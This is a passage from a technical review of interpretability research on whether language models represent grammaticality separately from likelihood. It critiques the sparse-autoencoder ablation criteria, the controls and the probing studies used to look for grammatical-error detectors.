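Even a perfect detector can fail F3. Suppose a well-formed sentence has a log-likelihood of −30 and its violating partner has −37.5. If removing the detector raises the violating sentence by 3 nats and leaves the well-formed one unchanged, the violating sentence is at −34.5, still 4.5 nats below its partner, and F3 fails. To pass, the ablation would have to make violating sentences more likely than their well-formed partners on average. That is harder when the model already separates the two well. This could be why each Gemma model passed F3 for only one phenomenon, though Hardy and Padó don't report the pre-ablation likelihood differences that would confirm it.

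The significance test in F3 doesn't have this fault. It compares the preference after targeted ablation with the preference after random ablation of the same pair. Both start from the same baseline, so the baseline cancels, leaving the difference in differences. In the GPT-2 results, F3 is ticked for every phenomenon with a positive average, whether or not this test was significant. If only significant results were ticked, five of the eight ticks would remain: filler-gap dependencies, s-selection, control and raising, quantifiers, and irregular forms. NPI licensing, argument structure and island effects would lose their ticks, and determiner-noun agreement would gain one. Binding is also marked as significant, but its numbers are inconsistent.

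### F2 confuses uncertainty with stability

No phenomenon passes F2 in the detailed GPT-2 results, but they fail for different reasons. Irregular forms and argument structure stayed within the limit of 0.05 but differed significantly from the random control. F2 rejected their features for changing well-formed sentences less than random features did, by 0.016 against 0.029 for irregular forms and, ignoring the sign, by 0.025 against 0.044 for argument structure. Control and raising exceeded the limit. Its candidate features lowered well-formed sentences by 0.088, which isn't significantly different from the 0.073 for random features, and the random features would have exceeded the limit too.

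The other ten failures look genuine, since the average shift in the well-formed sentences was 2.5 to 63 times as large as under the random control. If F2 only required the candidates to disturb well-formed sentences no more than random features do, irregular forms would fail only F1, where the effect on violating sentences is in the right direction but not significantly above the control.

F2 can also pass when it shouldn't, because it treats a non-significant difference as evidence of stability. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, count this among the most widespread misreadings of statistics in science. A non-significant result may mean that there is no difference worth caring about, or that the data are too few or too variable to reveal one. Lowering the threshold to 0.00025 makes F1 and F3 harder to pass, as intended, but makes F2 easier. For example,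 F2 now counts a shift in well-formed sentences with a p-value of 0.001 as stability, although that would normally be strong evidence of a change.

Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim that an effect is negligible. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the usual procedure, two one-sided tests. The researcher first chooses the smallest effect that would matter, δ, then runs one test to reject the possibility that the true effect is δ or more and another to reject the possibility that it is −δ or less. If both possibilities are rejected, the effect is too small to matter. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and δ. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a psychology paper on repeated opinions, uses the method and points out that an effect can pass even if it is significantly different from zero.

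For irregular forms, for example, the candidates moved well-formed sentences by 0.013 nats less than the random features did. The paper doesn't report standard errors, but suppose the standard error of this difference is 0.002 and δ is 0.05. The 90% interval then runs from about −0.016 to −0.010. F2 wrongly fails because the difference is clearly not zero, while the equivalence test passes because the difference is clearly too small to matter. If the standard error is instead 0.04, the interval runs from about −0.079 to +0.053, so a shift large enough to matter can't be ruled out. F2 wrongly passes because the difference isn't significant, while the equivalence test is correctly inconclusive.

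A fixed limit of δ = 0.05 is 8% of the effect on violating sentences (Δbad) for filler-gap dependencies, but more than twice that effect for control and raising. Setting δ as a share of Δbad, such as a tenth, would be closer to what "task-specific" means.

Either method of testing the average can still miss large changes in individual sentences. If an ablation raises the log-probability of half the well-formed sentences by 1 nat and lowers that of the other half by 1 nat, each sentence's probability changes by a factor of 2.7, but the average change in log-probability is zero. To catch this, one can average the absolute changes, compare the result with the same average for the random control, and run the equivalence test on the difference. Reporting the share of sentences that stay within the limit would also help.

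Something like this may have happened with island effects. The well-formed sentences lost 0.73 nats on average, compared with 0.01 under random ablation, but Hardy and Padó don't mark the difference as significant. A fifth of BLiMP contains about 13,400 pairs, or roughly 1,000 per phenomenon, so a small sample is unlikely to be the reason. The signed-rank test is less sensitive than an average to a few extreme values, so a minority of sentences with very large drops could have lowered the average while most changed little or went up. The difference may also have been significant, with the asterisk left out by mistake.

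### Numbers that do not add up

Some figures in this short preprint can't be reconciled. Subtracting an ablation's effect from the preference measured afterward should give the model's starting preference, which should be the same in the targeted and random runs. The runs agree to within rounding for 12 phenomena, but for binding the targeted run implies a starting preference of −1.05 and the random run implies +0.06. The random-control entry is probably a misprint, since the paper marks −1.04 as significantly greater than +0.06. The binding figures in the table above don't depend on that entry.

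The starting preferences recovered in this way favour the violating sentence in seven of the 13 phenomena, by 3.8 nats for NPI licensing and 3.1 for control and raising, even though the same paper reports that GPT-2 prefers the well-formed sentence in 80% of all pairs. A few extreme pairs could have pulled the averages that far, or the table could contain a sign error. Reversing all the signs wouldn't resolve the conflict, because the other six phenomena would then favour the violating sentence, including anaphor agreement by 3.8 nats. This is another reason to rely on the changes, Δbad and Δgood, rather than on the ticks for F3.

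The pass counts also conflict with the detailed results. According to the counts, six phenomena pass F2 on some layer of GPT-2, and two pass all three criteria at the same layer. The detailed results show no passes for F2. Hardy and Padó explain that they selected layers differently for the detailed results, showing each phenomenon at the layer where it satisfies the most criteria. But under that rule, at least two phenomena should appear with three ticks. Either some other setting changed between the two analyses or one of them contains an error.

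The detailed results come from layer 10 for eight phenomena and layer 7 for five, out of the 12 layers in GPT-2 small. These are the two deepest of the four layers that Hardy and Padó tested, so the paper's description of the best layers as being in the middle of the network needs correcting.

### Why they found no clean detectors

Hardy and Padó offer three possible explanations for the negative result. The sensitivity score may have missed the right features. The SAEs may not have recovered these features, perhaps because other features absorbed them. Or the relevant features may be spread over several layers, so an ablation at one layer can't isolate them.

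A spread over layers is the least convincing explanation. If several layers carried the violation signal, the others would compensate when it was removed from one, and violating sentences would barely change, so F1 would fail. Instead, F1 passed in most cases and F2 failed, and a spread over layers doesn't obviously explain why correct sentences would change.

There is good evidence against the score, which can rank general features as highly as specific ones. Choosing features by their activity also has a more basic problem. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that how a feature's activity varies with a behaviour does not, in general, determine the effect of intervening on that feature. In one of their examples, two numbers in the activations are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. The first number therefore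 tracks the output perfectly, but changing it alone doesn't affect the output.

They also tested this on four models with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), including GPT-2, using 11 tasks such as recalling capitals and doing simple arithmetic. In one case, Gemma 2 had to complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a discovery method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

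As an alternative they estimate each feature's effect from the gradient, which gives the output's response to a small change in each activation. Multiplying the gradient by the change that an ablation would make, and averaging over prompts, gives what they call the intervention attribution:

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

For single features whose ablation had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91 to 97% of cases, compared with 17 to 35% for a linear probe. The probe's accuracy looks worse than guessing partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong, and the probe often predicted no change for features active only at tokens it didn't read.

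Guo and colleagues' comparison of selection methods bears most directly on the grammar experiment. In most combinations of model and task, sets of features chosen by attribution had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by the difference between two classes' average activations, which is the kind of difference the sensitivity score measures. This fits the three phenomena in which removing the candidates made violating sentences less likely. The score had correctly found features that were more active on errors, but it doesn't measure whether those features make errors more or less likely. However, Guo and colleagues selected for large effects, while F2 is about selective ones, and a general fluency feature can have a very large effect without being selective.

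The SAEs may also be a cause. No ranking can find a detector that is missing from the dictionary, and the absorption that Chanin and colleagues found could have hidden one. Earlier work suggests that SAEs aren't the only cause, though. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Duan and others that located single units by comparing activity on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Ablating those units raised the model's perplexity, a measure based on its average surprisal, on grammatical sentences. Ablation therefore affected results on correct text even without an SAE, though in a different direction from most of the GPT-2 results above.

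Unstable selection is unlikely to be the reason, at least for units. Kryvosheieva and colleagues split each BLiMP paradigm in half and selected the top 1% of units using each half. Between 63% and 95% of the units were the same, depending on the paradigm. When they randomly relabelled half of the grammatical sentences as "ungrammatical", the overlap fell to 1%, which is chance level. So the contrast between good and bad sentences picks out a reproducible set of units. But units that respond to unlikely text would be just as reproducible, because the bad sentences are less likely in both halves.

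Hardy and Padó also found that no feature appeared consistently in the candidate sets of all the phenomena, which they take as evidence against a unified violation detector. This evidence is fairly weak, because each list has only 15 features and would omit one that ranked 16th for that phenomenon. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used a longer list and also found no unit common to all 67 paradigms, but one unit in Gemma was common to 52. The signal could also be spread over many features, which is one way to reconcile Hardy and Padó's finding with the probes of Li and Kim and Wang and colleagues.

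On balance, the best explanation for the results is a fault in the score, together with some real mixing inside the features it selected. Ranking the same SAE features in another way and repeating the ablations would show how much each contributes. If features with little activity on correct sentences passed a corrected F2, the problem was in the original score. If no ranking produced such features, the problem would more likely lie in the SAEs or the model itself. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published this test, a reply to the May 2026 preprint, or a replication of it.

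## Which comparisons tell a specific effect from a general one?

In Hardy and Padó's GPT-2 results, the difference in differences was above zero for 12 of 13 phenomena. This could reflect an effect on grammar or a general change in the model's confidence. The comparison cancels out anything that affects both sentences equally, but a general change in confidence affects them unequally.

Suppose that after "The keys" a model considers only three words: "are", "fell" and "is". Now flatten the distribution by raising its temperature, which means dividing every log-probability by a number T and rescaling so that the probabilities again add up to one. With T = 1.5, the probabilities change as follows:

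| Next word | Before | After | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| are | 0.90 | 0.79 | −0.13 |
| fell | 0.09 | 0.17 | +0.64 |
| is | 0.01 | 0.04 | +1.37 |

The ungrammatical verb gains 1.37 nats and the correct one loses 0.13, so the pairwise score shifts by 1.50 nats although nothing about grammar has changed. "Fell", which is also correct after "The keys", gains too, only because it was unlikely.

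The rescaling is the same for every word, so it cancels within the pair and leaves

Δbad − Δgood = (1 − 1/T) · [log P(good) − log P(bad)]

With T = 1.5, the effect is a third of the original 4.5-nat gap. The more strongly the model preferred the correct verb, the larger the effect looks. With a gap of 7.6 nats, as in the earlier worked example, a temperature of only 1.05 produces an effect of 0.36 nats, close to the largest difference in differences in the GPT-2 results (0.38). Flattening probably doesn't explain all of those results, though, because the published figures imply that GPT-2 originally preferred the violating sentences for several phenomena. In those cases, flattening would move the score in the opposite direction.

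Checking the correct verb doesn't always reveal the problem. If the three probabilities are 0.99, 0.009 and 0.001, the same temperature lowers the correct verb's log probability by only 0.04 nats, which is within Hardy and Padó's limit for well-formed sentences, but raises the ungrammatical verb's by 2.26 nats. Flattening also changes the probabilities of the other words in a sentence. These changes usually total more than 0.04 nats, but gains on unlikely words can offset losses on likely ones.

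Accuracy is less likely to mislead, because changing the temperature never changes how words rank by probability. If "are" is more probable than "is", it stays more probable however flat the distribution becomes. But accuracy misses any effect too small to change which word ranks higher.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes two types of neuron in the last layer that make this kind of change. A neuron here is a unit that adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled by how active the unit is.

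The first type, entropy neurons, is named after entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. How these neurons work depends on the model's last steps. LayerNorm, a normalisation step, subtracts the mean from the numbers in the residual stream and divides them by their standard deviation. A matrix called the unembedding then converts the result into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the model turns the logits into probabilities.

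In GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, the unembedding maps about a dozen directions to almost zero, and entropy neurons write almost exclusively into those. Their output barely affects the logits directly, but it makes the residual stream larger, so LayerNorm divides everything by a larger number. All the logits then shrink by the same factor, which is equivalent to raising the temperature. For example, if the part of the stream that affects the logits has length 3 and an entropy neuron adds a component of length 4 at right angles to it, the total length becomes 5. The logits shrink to three fifths of their size, which is equivalent to a temperature of about 1.67.

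To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed neurons at their average activity and measured the change in the model's loss, once with LayerNorm adjusting as usual and once with its divisor held at the original value. The two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 random neurons, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons. In some cases, only a small fraction of the entropy neuron's effect remained once the divisor was fixed.

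One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 small slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when the model is confident and wrong. It is especially active in repeated text, where the model can predict the next token by copying. When its activity during the second copy of a passage was capped at its average from the first, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. Disabling three attention heads that detect repetition brought the neuron's activity close to its level before the repetition, so earlier parts of the model control it.

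This matters for the grammar experiment because the SAE features behind the detailed GPT-2 results came from layers 7 and 10, so they can affect the entropy neurons in the final layer, layer 11. Removing a feature that normally suppresses entropy neurons would flatten the distribution, as in the table above, while removing one that excites them would sharpen it and make the ungrammatical verb less likely. Repeating the ablations with the LayerNorm divisor fixed would show how much of the effect depends on changes in that divisor.

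Token-frequency neurons, the second type, raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the log of its frequency in the training text. This moves the prediction towards or away from the token frequencies, which the model tends to fall back on when it is uncertain. Stolfo and colleagues studied these neurons mainly in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, whose training text is public. One neuron in that model moves predictions towards the token frequencies by suppressing common tokens. They take this to mean that the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies.

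In a minimal pair, boosting common tokens favours the more common verb. If "is" is more common than "are", the boost favours the error in "\*The keys is" but the correct verb in "The key is". Using each verb as the error equally often can largely cancel this effect. This balancing doesn't work for flattening the output distribution, which favours the less likely verb in both cases.

Later work mostly supports this account but complicates it. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) ablated the three strongest confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium, which changed entropy far more than loss. Versions of the model without LayerNorm are overconfident, but losing these neurons explains only part of that. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in models before and after post-training, so these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence.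 *Emergent Specialization* describes neurons with an exceptionally strong influence on the prediction of rare tokens.

*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) argues that the unembedding stores frequency information as a direction spread over many coordinates, and that frequency neurons only move the model along that direction. A simple fit recovers the direction without running the model, so researchers could check how much of an ablation's effect lies along it.

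*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) ablated entropy neurons in models given prompts that conflicted with what they had learned in training. This had a larger effect on whether the models used the prompt or their training than ablating any of 100 random sets of neurons did. But entropy neurons also regulate confidence on many kinds of text, so this comparison doesn't show that they are specialized for choosing between sources of knowledge. They probably do more than rescale the logits, because changing the temperature alone can't change which answer ranks first.

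### Random features, in equal number

For sparse autoencoders, removing an equal number of random features is a weak control, because removing an inactive feature changes nothing. Suppose a dictionary has 65,536 features, of which 100 are active at each token. A random set of 15 would contain no active feature at about 98% of tokens. Hardy and Padó improved this control by excluding features with a score of zero, but it could still include a feature active in only one sentence in a thousand.

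The control is more meaningful for the model's own units, which almost always have some activation to remove. Kryvosheieva and colleagues varied the share of units that they set to zero. Averaged over seven models, accuracy on BLiMP fell by the following amounts, in percentage points:

| Share of units removed | Selected units | Random units | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 | 5.5 |
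| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 | 4.5 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 | 1.2 |

At 5%, removing random units causes most of the drop that removing the selected units does. The gap also narrows at 1% when the researchers set the units to an average value instead of zero, with drops of 7.88 points for selected units and 5.82 for random ones. Intervening on the selected units lowers performance more in every version, but how specific their effect looks depends heavily on the size and type of the intervention.

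The averages also obscure large differences between models. Gemma lost 20.91 points and Mistral lost 12.72, but the other models lost only 3.9 on average, and DeepSeek lost less than the average for random units. The evidence that these units matter for grammar is therefore strong for Gemma and Mistral and fairly weak for the rest.

### Random features that are just as active

A better control uses random features matched to the candidates in how often and how strongly they are active. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (July 2026) used this control for tasks in which Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) had to work from information in the prompt: copying from a random sequence, matching words to arbitrary labels, applying invented rules and translating words.

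For each task, the researchers selected the SAE features that were active at the end of at least 90% of prompts, with a similar requirement for each family of prompts. This gave between 4 and 78 features, depending on the task and the type of SAE. They removed all the features in a set at once and tested only on prompts that the intact model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They then repeated the test with 20 matched sets of other features.

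Removing nine features selected for the label task reduced accuracy to 18.4%, compared with an average of 93.6% when matched sets were removed. In all 12 combinations of task and SAE type, removing the selected features did more harm than removing the matched sets did on average, though sometimes only slightly. The gap was smallest for copying with a standard SAE, where accuracy was 95.7% with the selected features removed and 98.3% with the matched ones removed.

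These results are good evidence that the features' effects don't come only from how active they are. However, the control features can't match the selected ones perfectly. The researchers selected every feature that met their thresholds, so each control feature must have been active less often or less evenly across the prompts. A modest difference of this kind seems unlikely to explain a fall to 18.4%, but it might explain some of the smaller effects.

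Matching for activity also doesn't show that a feature is specific to one task. With one type of SAE, four of the five copying features were also among the nine for the label task. These four may carry out a step that both tasks require, as the researchers suggest. Or they may represent something more general, such as the fact that an answer comes next, which is true at the end of every prompt. Measuring the effect of the same ablation on ordinary text would help separate these explanations.

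The same limitation applies to grammar. A feature that tracks surprisal could easily have more effect on an ungrammatical sentence than an equally active feature that tracks something else, such as a word's position in the sentence.

### Shuffled labels and substituted words

Researchers can also keep the selection method and change what it contrasts. Kryvosheieva and colleagues do this with the random relabelling described earlier, which they call BLiMP-Control. If the method picked units with unusually large or variable activations, or units that respond to BLiMP's sentence templates, it would have found much the same units in both halves of the relabelled data, but the overlap was at chance level. The control doesn't rule out that the selected units respond to a sentence's likelihood rather than its grammar, because relabelling removes both differences between the two groups.

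A second condition, BLiMP-Lex, comes closer to a test of likelihood. The researchers took grammatical sentences and replaced the first noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency. They checked about 1,000 pairs for each type of replacement by hand to make sure only the meaning had changed. They then selected the units that best separated the original sentences from the altered ones and compared them with the units for agreement.

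The overlap was 13.33%, compared with the following figures for grammatical violations:

| Agreement units compared with | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Units for another type of agreement | 15.26 to 23.17% |
| Units for substituted words | 13.33% |
| Units for grammatical phenomena other than agreement | 5.72 to 8.23% |
| Chance | 1% |

Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that the agreement units mainly capture syntax, because they overlap somewhat less with the substitution units than with the units for other types of agreement. But the agreement units overlap more with the substitution units than with the units for most other grammatical errors. This is hard to explain if the agreement units respond only to grammar, so some of them may respond to any odd or unexpected word.

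The comparison is rough. The word substitutions came from all the BLiMP phenomena pooled together, whereas each grammatical comparison used a single phenomenon, and pooling could change the overlap. The substitutes could also be up to ten times as common or as rare as the original words. Kryvosheieva and colleagues don't report how much the substitutions changed the sentences' likelihood, which matters because a substitution that leaves the likelihood unchanged can't test for a surprisal unit.

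These measures of overlap also don't show what the shared units do. One could test this by ablating the agreement units and measuring the effect on the substituted sentences. If ablation made those sentences more likely by as much as it did agreement violations that were equally surprising before ablation, the units would be responding to surprise.

### Equal disturbance to ordinary text

Two sets of features can be equally active and still differ in how much the model's output depends on them. A fairer comparison therefore adjusts the interventions until they disturb the model's output on ordinary text equally, then tests their effect on the target task.

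Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, provide the most direct example. They selected about 1% of the neurons in each layer, choosing those whose inputs over a long text were distributed very differently from a bell curve, and set only the negative inputs of these neurons to zero. The selection did not compare good and bad sentences, so the neurons can't have been chosen because of the gap in likelihood between such sentences.

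For the control, they did the same to the neurons closest to a bell curve, adding more of these until perplexity on Wikipedia text had risen as much as it had under the first intervention. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, this took about 40% of the neurons. Although perplexity was equal, only the first intervention greatly reduced accuracy on BLiMP and on another large collection of minimal pairs. On eight benchmarks of science questions, common sense and reading, the control raised the error rate by about 11 percentage points on average, compared with about 4 for the first intervention.

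This pattern is called a double dissociation. If the interventions differed only in how much general damage they did, the more damaging one would do more harm on both kinds of test. Here each did more harm on one kind, so the first intervention must have had an effect more closely connected with grammar. One exception is the benchmark TruthfulQA, where the first intervention did more harm (5 points compared with 2). Two other models gave broadly similar results, though grammatical accuracy fell less in Qwen than in Llama and Mistral.

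Two interventions can produce equal perplexity but impair the prediction of different words. In Llama, the first intervention raised surprisal mainly at determiners, auxiliaries, particles and punctuation, rather than at nouns, main verbs or adjectives. Many minimal pairs depend on function words, while questions about science depend more on content words. So the neurons may help the model predict function words in general. This would be a specific role in syntax, but a different one from detecting grammatical errors.

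Matching also matters when researchers steer along directions instead of ablating neurons. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) measured a direction's capacity, which is how strongly the output responds to a small movement along that direction. Across four models and 50 concepts, directions calculated as the difference between average activations had 90.4% more capacity than random directions of equal length, and linear probe directions had 37.6% more.

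A random direction of the same length is therefore too weak a control. For small interventions, the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far a distribution has moved, grows with the square of capacity. A direction with 90% more capacity than the random one produces about 3.6 times the divergence, so the random intervention would have to be about 1.9 times as strong to match it.

Shafran and Geva also found that, as long as the generated text remained fluent, about 94.5% of the gain in token probability went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely. The pattern was much the same for learned and random directions. In a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, the top 2.5% is about 1,250 tokens, which will often include the wrong form of a verb. An intervention that raises the probability of "is" after "The keys" may therefore only be doing what a random one of equal strength would do.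 This evidence comes from steering, so it may not apply fully to ablation.

To apply this comparison to the grammar experiment, a researcher would first ablate the candidate features and measure the KL divergence this causes in the model's predictions on ordinary text. They would then choose control features, as many as needed, whose ablation causes the same KL divergence on that text. If the candidates still produce a larger difference in differences on minimal pairs, a larger overall effect on predictions can't be the reason.

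Two interventions with equal KL divergence can flatten the output distribution by different amounts, because one may spread probability out while the other changes how the words rank. An extra control that takes little compute is to leave the model intact and change its output temperature until the average entropy matches that of the ablated model. The resulting change in log-likelihood shows the effect of losing or gaining confidence alone.

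### When harm to correct sentences counts as evidence

Researchers can interpret the same result in opposite ways. In *How Syntax Specialization Emerges in Language Models*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) looked for units whose activity separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences more strongly for one phenomenon than for others. If ablating these units raised perplexity on grammatical sentences more than ablating random units did, they took this as evidence that the units matter for syntax. In a test that uses grammatical sentences as the control, the same rise would count against the units, because it shows that their effect isn't limited to ungrammatical sentences.

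The right reading depends on what the unit is supposed to do. For example, the model needs a feature that represents "keys" as plural in order to predict "are", so removing that feature should make a correct sentence less probable. Suppose that without it, "are" and "is" split their combined probability of 0.91 equally, while "fell" stays at 0.09 because it fits singular and plural subjects equally well. The next table compares the resulting changes in log-probability with those from raising the temperature and from removing a detector that responds only after an error.

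| Next word after "The keys" | Temperature raised to 1.5 | Plural feature removed | Error detector removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| are | −0.13 | −0.68 | 0 |
| fell | +0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| is | +1.37 | +3.82 | 0 |

In this example, the plural feature is entirely specific to agreement, but removing it lowers the correct verb's log-probability by 0.68 nats, so it would fail a well-formed control. Duan and colleagues' reading is right for such a feature. An error detector can affect only the words after an error, so removing it changes nothing in a well-formed sentence, and the well-formed control is right for a feature claimed to be an error detector.

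Ablating the plural feature and raising the temperature can both make "are" less probable and "is" more probable after a plural subject, so comparing only those two verbs can't distinguish them. Adding "fell" to the comparison can, because most English past-tense verbs don't change with the number of the subject. The same method works across whole sentences, since "The keys fell off the table" requires no agreement. If ablating a unit raises the surprisal of "are" in one sentence but leaves that of "fell" nearly unchanged in another, the unit probably supports agreement. If both change, its effect is more general.

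A rise in perplexity over whole grammatical sentences doesn't distinguish a specific effect from a general one, even when it is larger than the rise from removing random units, because removing a unit that helps with prediction of any kind would also raise perplexity. Duan and colleagues' comparison between phenomena helps somewhat, since a unit that responds equally to every error would not stand out for any one phenomenon. But some errors are more unlikely than others. If an error in one phenomenon lowers the log-likelihood by 8 nats and errors elsewhere lower it by 3, a unit that tracks surprisal will appear selective for that phenomenon.

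Hardy and Padó's GPT-2 features are hard to defend as either general fluency features or task-specific ones. Removing features that help the model process correct syntax should lower the probability it assigns to correct sentences, but removing these features usually raised it.

### What each comparison rules out

The controls complement one another, and a strong claim about an error detector would need several of them.

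| Comparison | Explanation it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Equal number of random features | Removing any features would have the same effect | The candidates may simply be more active |
| Random features matched for activity | The ablation removed more activity | The output may depend more on these features for all text |
| Shuffled labels | The selection picked up noise, sentence templates or unusually variable units | Likelihood, because shuffling removes that difference too |
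| Correct sentences with substituted words | The features respond to any unexpected word, provided the substitutes are equally surprising | The features may respond to several kinds of grammatical error |
| Equal disturbance to ordinary text | The ablation does more damage overall | The damage may fall on certain words, such as function words |
| Temperature change with equal entropy | The model became more or less confident | A shift towards common or rare words |
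| Correct sentences that don't need the rule | The feature affects correct text in general | The feature may support the rule without detecting errors |

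## Do models represent grammaticality separately from likelihood?

A model could represent grammaticality separately from likelihood even if no ablation has isolated that representation. Two studies from 2026 used probes, and both found that models' activations differ between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in a way that likelihood doesn't explain well. Neither study changed the activations to test whether the models' behaviour depends on this difference.

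### A probe trained on damaged sentences

Wang and colleagues wanted to train a probe without using any of the linguists' test sentences. They took 50,000 sentences from newspaper articles and Project Gutenberg books and made a damaged copy of each by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring words. For instance, an insertion changed "They had to do it" to "They had to Krenz do it". They then trained a logistic classifier to tell the originals from the damaged copies using a language model's activations at the last token, usually a full stop. They did this for six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, choosing for each the layer that worked best on held-out damaged sentences.

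The next table compares the probe with average log-likelihood per token on three collections of test sentences. CoLA contains single sentences labelled acceptable or unacceptable, and SyntaxGym contains groups of related sentences. The first row gives the share of pairs in which the good sentence scored higher. The other rows use the earlier measure of how well scores separate unpaired sentences, where 0.5 means no separation. Each range covers the 95% confidence intervals of all six models.

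| Test | Log-likelihood | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, in pairs | 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| BLiMP, unpaired | 0.58 to 0.62 | 0.71 to 0.79 |
| CoLA | 0.62 to 0.70 | 0.74 to 0.82 |
| SyntaxGym | 0.49 to 0.56 | 0.55 to 0.71 |

The probe helps most with unpaired sentences, where probability does badly. For subject-verb agreement in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the probe scores 0.84 at separating unpaired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, compared with 0.61 for probability. For ellipsis, however, log-likelihood picked the grammatical sentence of a pair more often than the probe did in all six models.

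These results alone don't show that the probe detects grammaticality. A randomly inserted word is nearly always very unlikely, so the probe could have learned to separate the training sentences by tracking surprisal. Researchers find features by contrasting good and bad sentences, and that contrast has the same flaw.

Wang and colleagues therefore also tested the probe on pairs in which both sentences are grammatical but one is less plausible, such as an actor winning an award and an actor winning a battle. Implausible sentences are usually less likely too, so a probe that tracked likelihood should do about as well on these pairs as log-likelihood does. The probe did substantially worse. This is the study's most useful result, because a probe for grammar should fail when the sentences don't differ in grammaticality.

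This evidence is still not conclusive, because a probe that had learned to detect extremely surprising words would also do worse on plausibility pairs than on grammar. Random insertions and shuffles make some words extremely surprising, while "battle" after "The actor won the" is only mildly so. Testing the probe on correct sentences that contain a very unlikely word, such as an obscure surname, would help rule out this explanation.

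The probe also transferred to six other languages, where it usually separated good sentences from bad ones better than log-likelihood did. With the largest Gemma model, for example, it scored 0.65 on Russian sentences, compared with 0.47 for log-likelihood. This transfer is consistent with the probe detecting a representation of grammaticality, but also with it detecting surprise, which isn't specific to English either.

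### How the same activations can carry both

If the probe mostly measured likelihood, it should rank sentences much as log-likelihood does. Wang and colleagues found rank correlations between the two of only 0.09 to 0.47, depending on the model and the collection. Even at the highest correlation, the two rankings share only about 22% of their variation (0.47 squared).

They also found that a linear regression on activations from the probe's layer could predict the average log-likelihood of the text so far, with an R² of 0.51 to 0.73 (about half to three quarters of the variation). They fitted the regression to undamaged sentences and tested it on the three English collections pooled. Giving the grammaticality probe the log-likelihood as an extra input didn't consistently improve the probe's performance.

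These findings are compatible because a probe can combine activations in a way that cancels what it doesn't need. Suppose two numbers in a model's activations, a and b, both rise with surprisal, and a also rises by 1 when there is a violation:

| Sentence | Surprisal | a | b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and correct | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The same sentence with an error | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Rare and correct | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

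A probe that computes a − b detects the violation perfectly and ignores surprisal, and a probe that reads only b recovers surprisal exactly. Neither number alone is a clean violation detector, because both carry surprisal. A researcher looking for the number that differs most between the correct sentence and its ungrammatical partner would choose a, and setting a to zero would disturb the correct sentences too. Probes can therefore separate violations from surprisal in a model where ablating a single number disrupts both.

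In real models the signal for grammaticality is also highly redundant. Wang and colleagues pooled the activations of all layers and limited their probe to 0.01% of them, about 10 numbers, and it still worked well on BLiMP. Even random subsets gave useful probes, though worse ones.

### The difference between two averages

Li and Kim used mass-mean probing, which is the difference of averages described earlier. If μ¹ is the average activation vector for grammatical sentences and μ⁰ the one for ungrammatical sentences, the probe is:

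θ = μ¹ − μ⁰

g(x) = σ(θᵀx)

Here x is a new sentence's activation vector minus an overall average, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probe labels the sentence grammatical if g(x) is above 0.5, which happens exactly when θᵀx is positive.

This method can't learn to cancel anything because it doesn't account for how the activations vary together. In the example above, the ungrammatical sentence is higher than its correct partner by 2 in a and 1 in b, so the method scores sentences by 2a + b. The common correct sentence scores 6, the one with the error scores 11 and the rare correct one scores 15, so the rare sentence looks the most ungrammatical.

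*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that the best linear classifier for two groups with the same spread is Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference between their averages and Σ describes how the activations vary together within each group. This direction matches Δμ itself only in special cases. Wang and colleagues' logistic probe is closer to Σ⁻¹Δμ, while Li and Kim's probe uses Δμ, which makes it more easily influenced by likelihood. If Li and Kim's probe passes a test that separates grammaticality from likelihood, that is therefore stronger evidence that models represent the two separately.

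Li and Kim applied the method to the last layer of 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They counted a probe as successful if its average accuracy was significantly higher than that of probes fitted to shuffled labels, by at least 5 percentage points. Probes fitted to example sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook succeeded on 13.4% to 94.0% of BLiMP's 67 paradigms, with the lowest share in the smallest model and the highest in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters.

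The probes at the token just before the error, which found no difference, served as a control. They scored between 2.62 points below and 1.65 points above the shuffled ones, even though the two sentences of a pair may already differ in wording there, so differences in wording alone don't make a probe succeed. However, surprisal rises at the same word that makes the sentence ungrammatical, so a probe for surprisal would also fail before that word and succeed afterwards.

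### Breaking the link with likelihood

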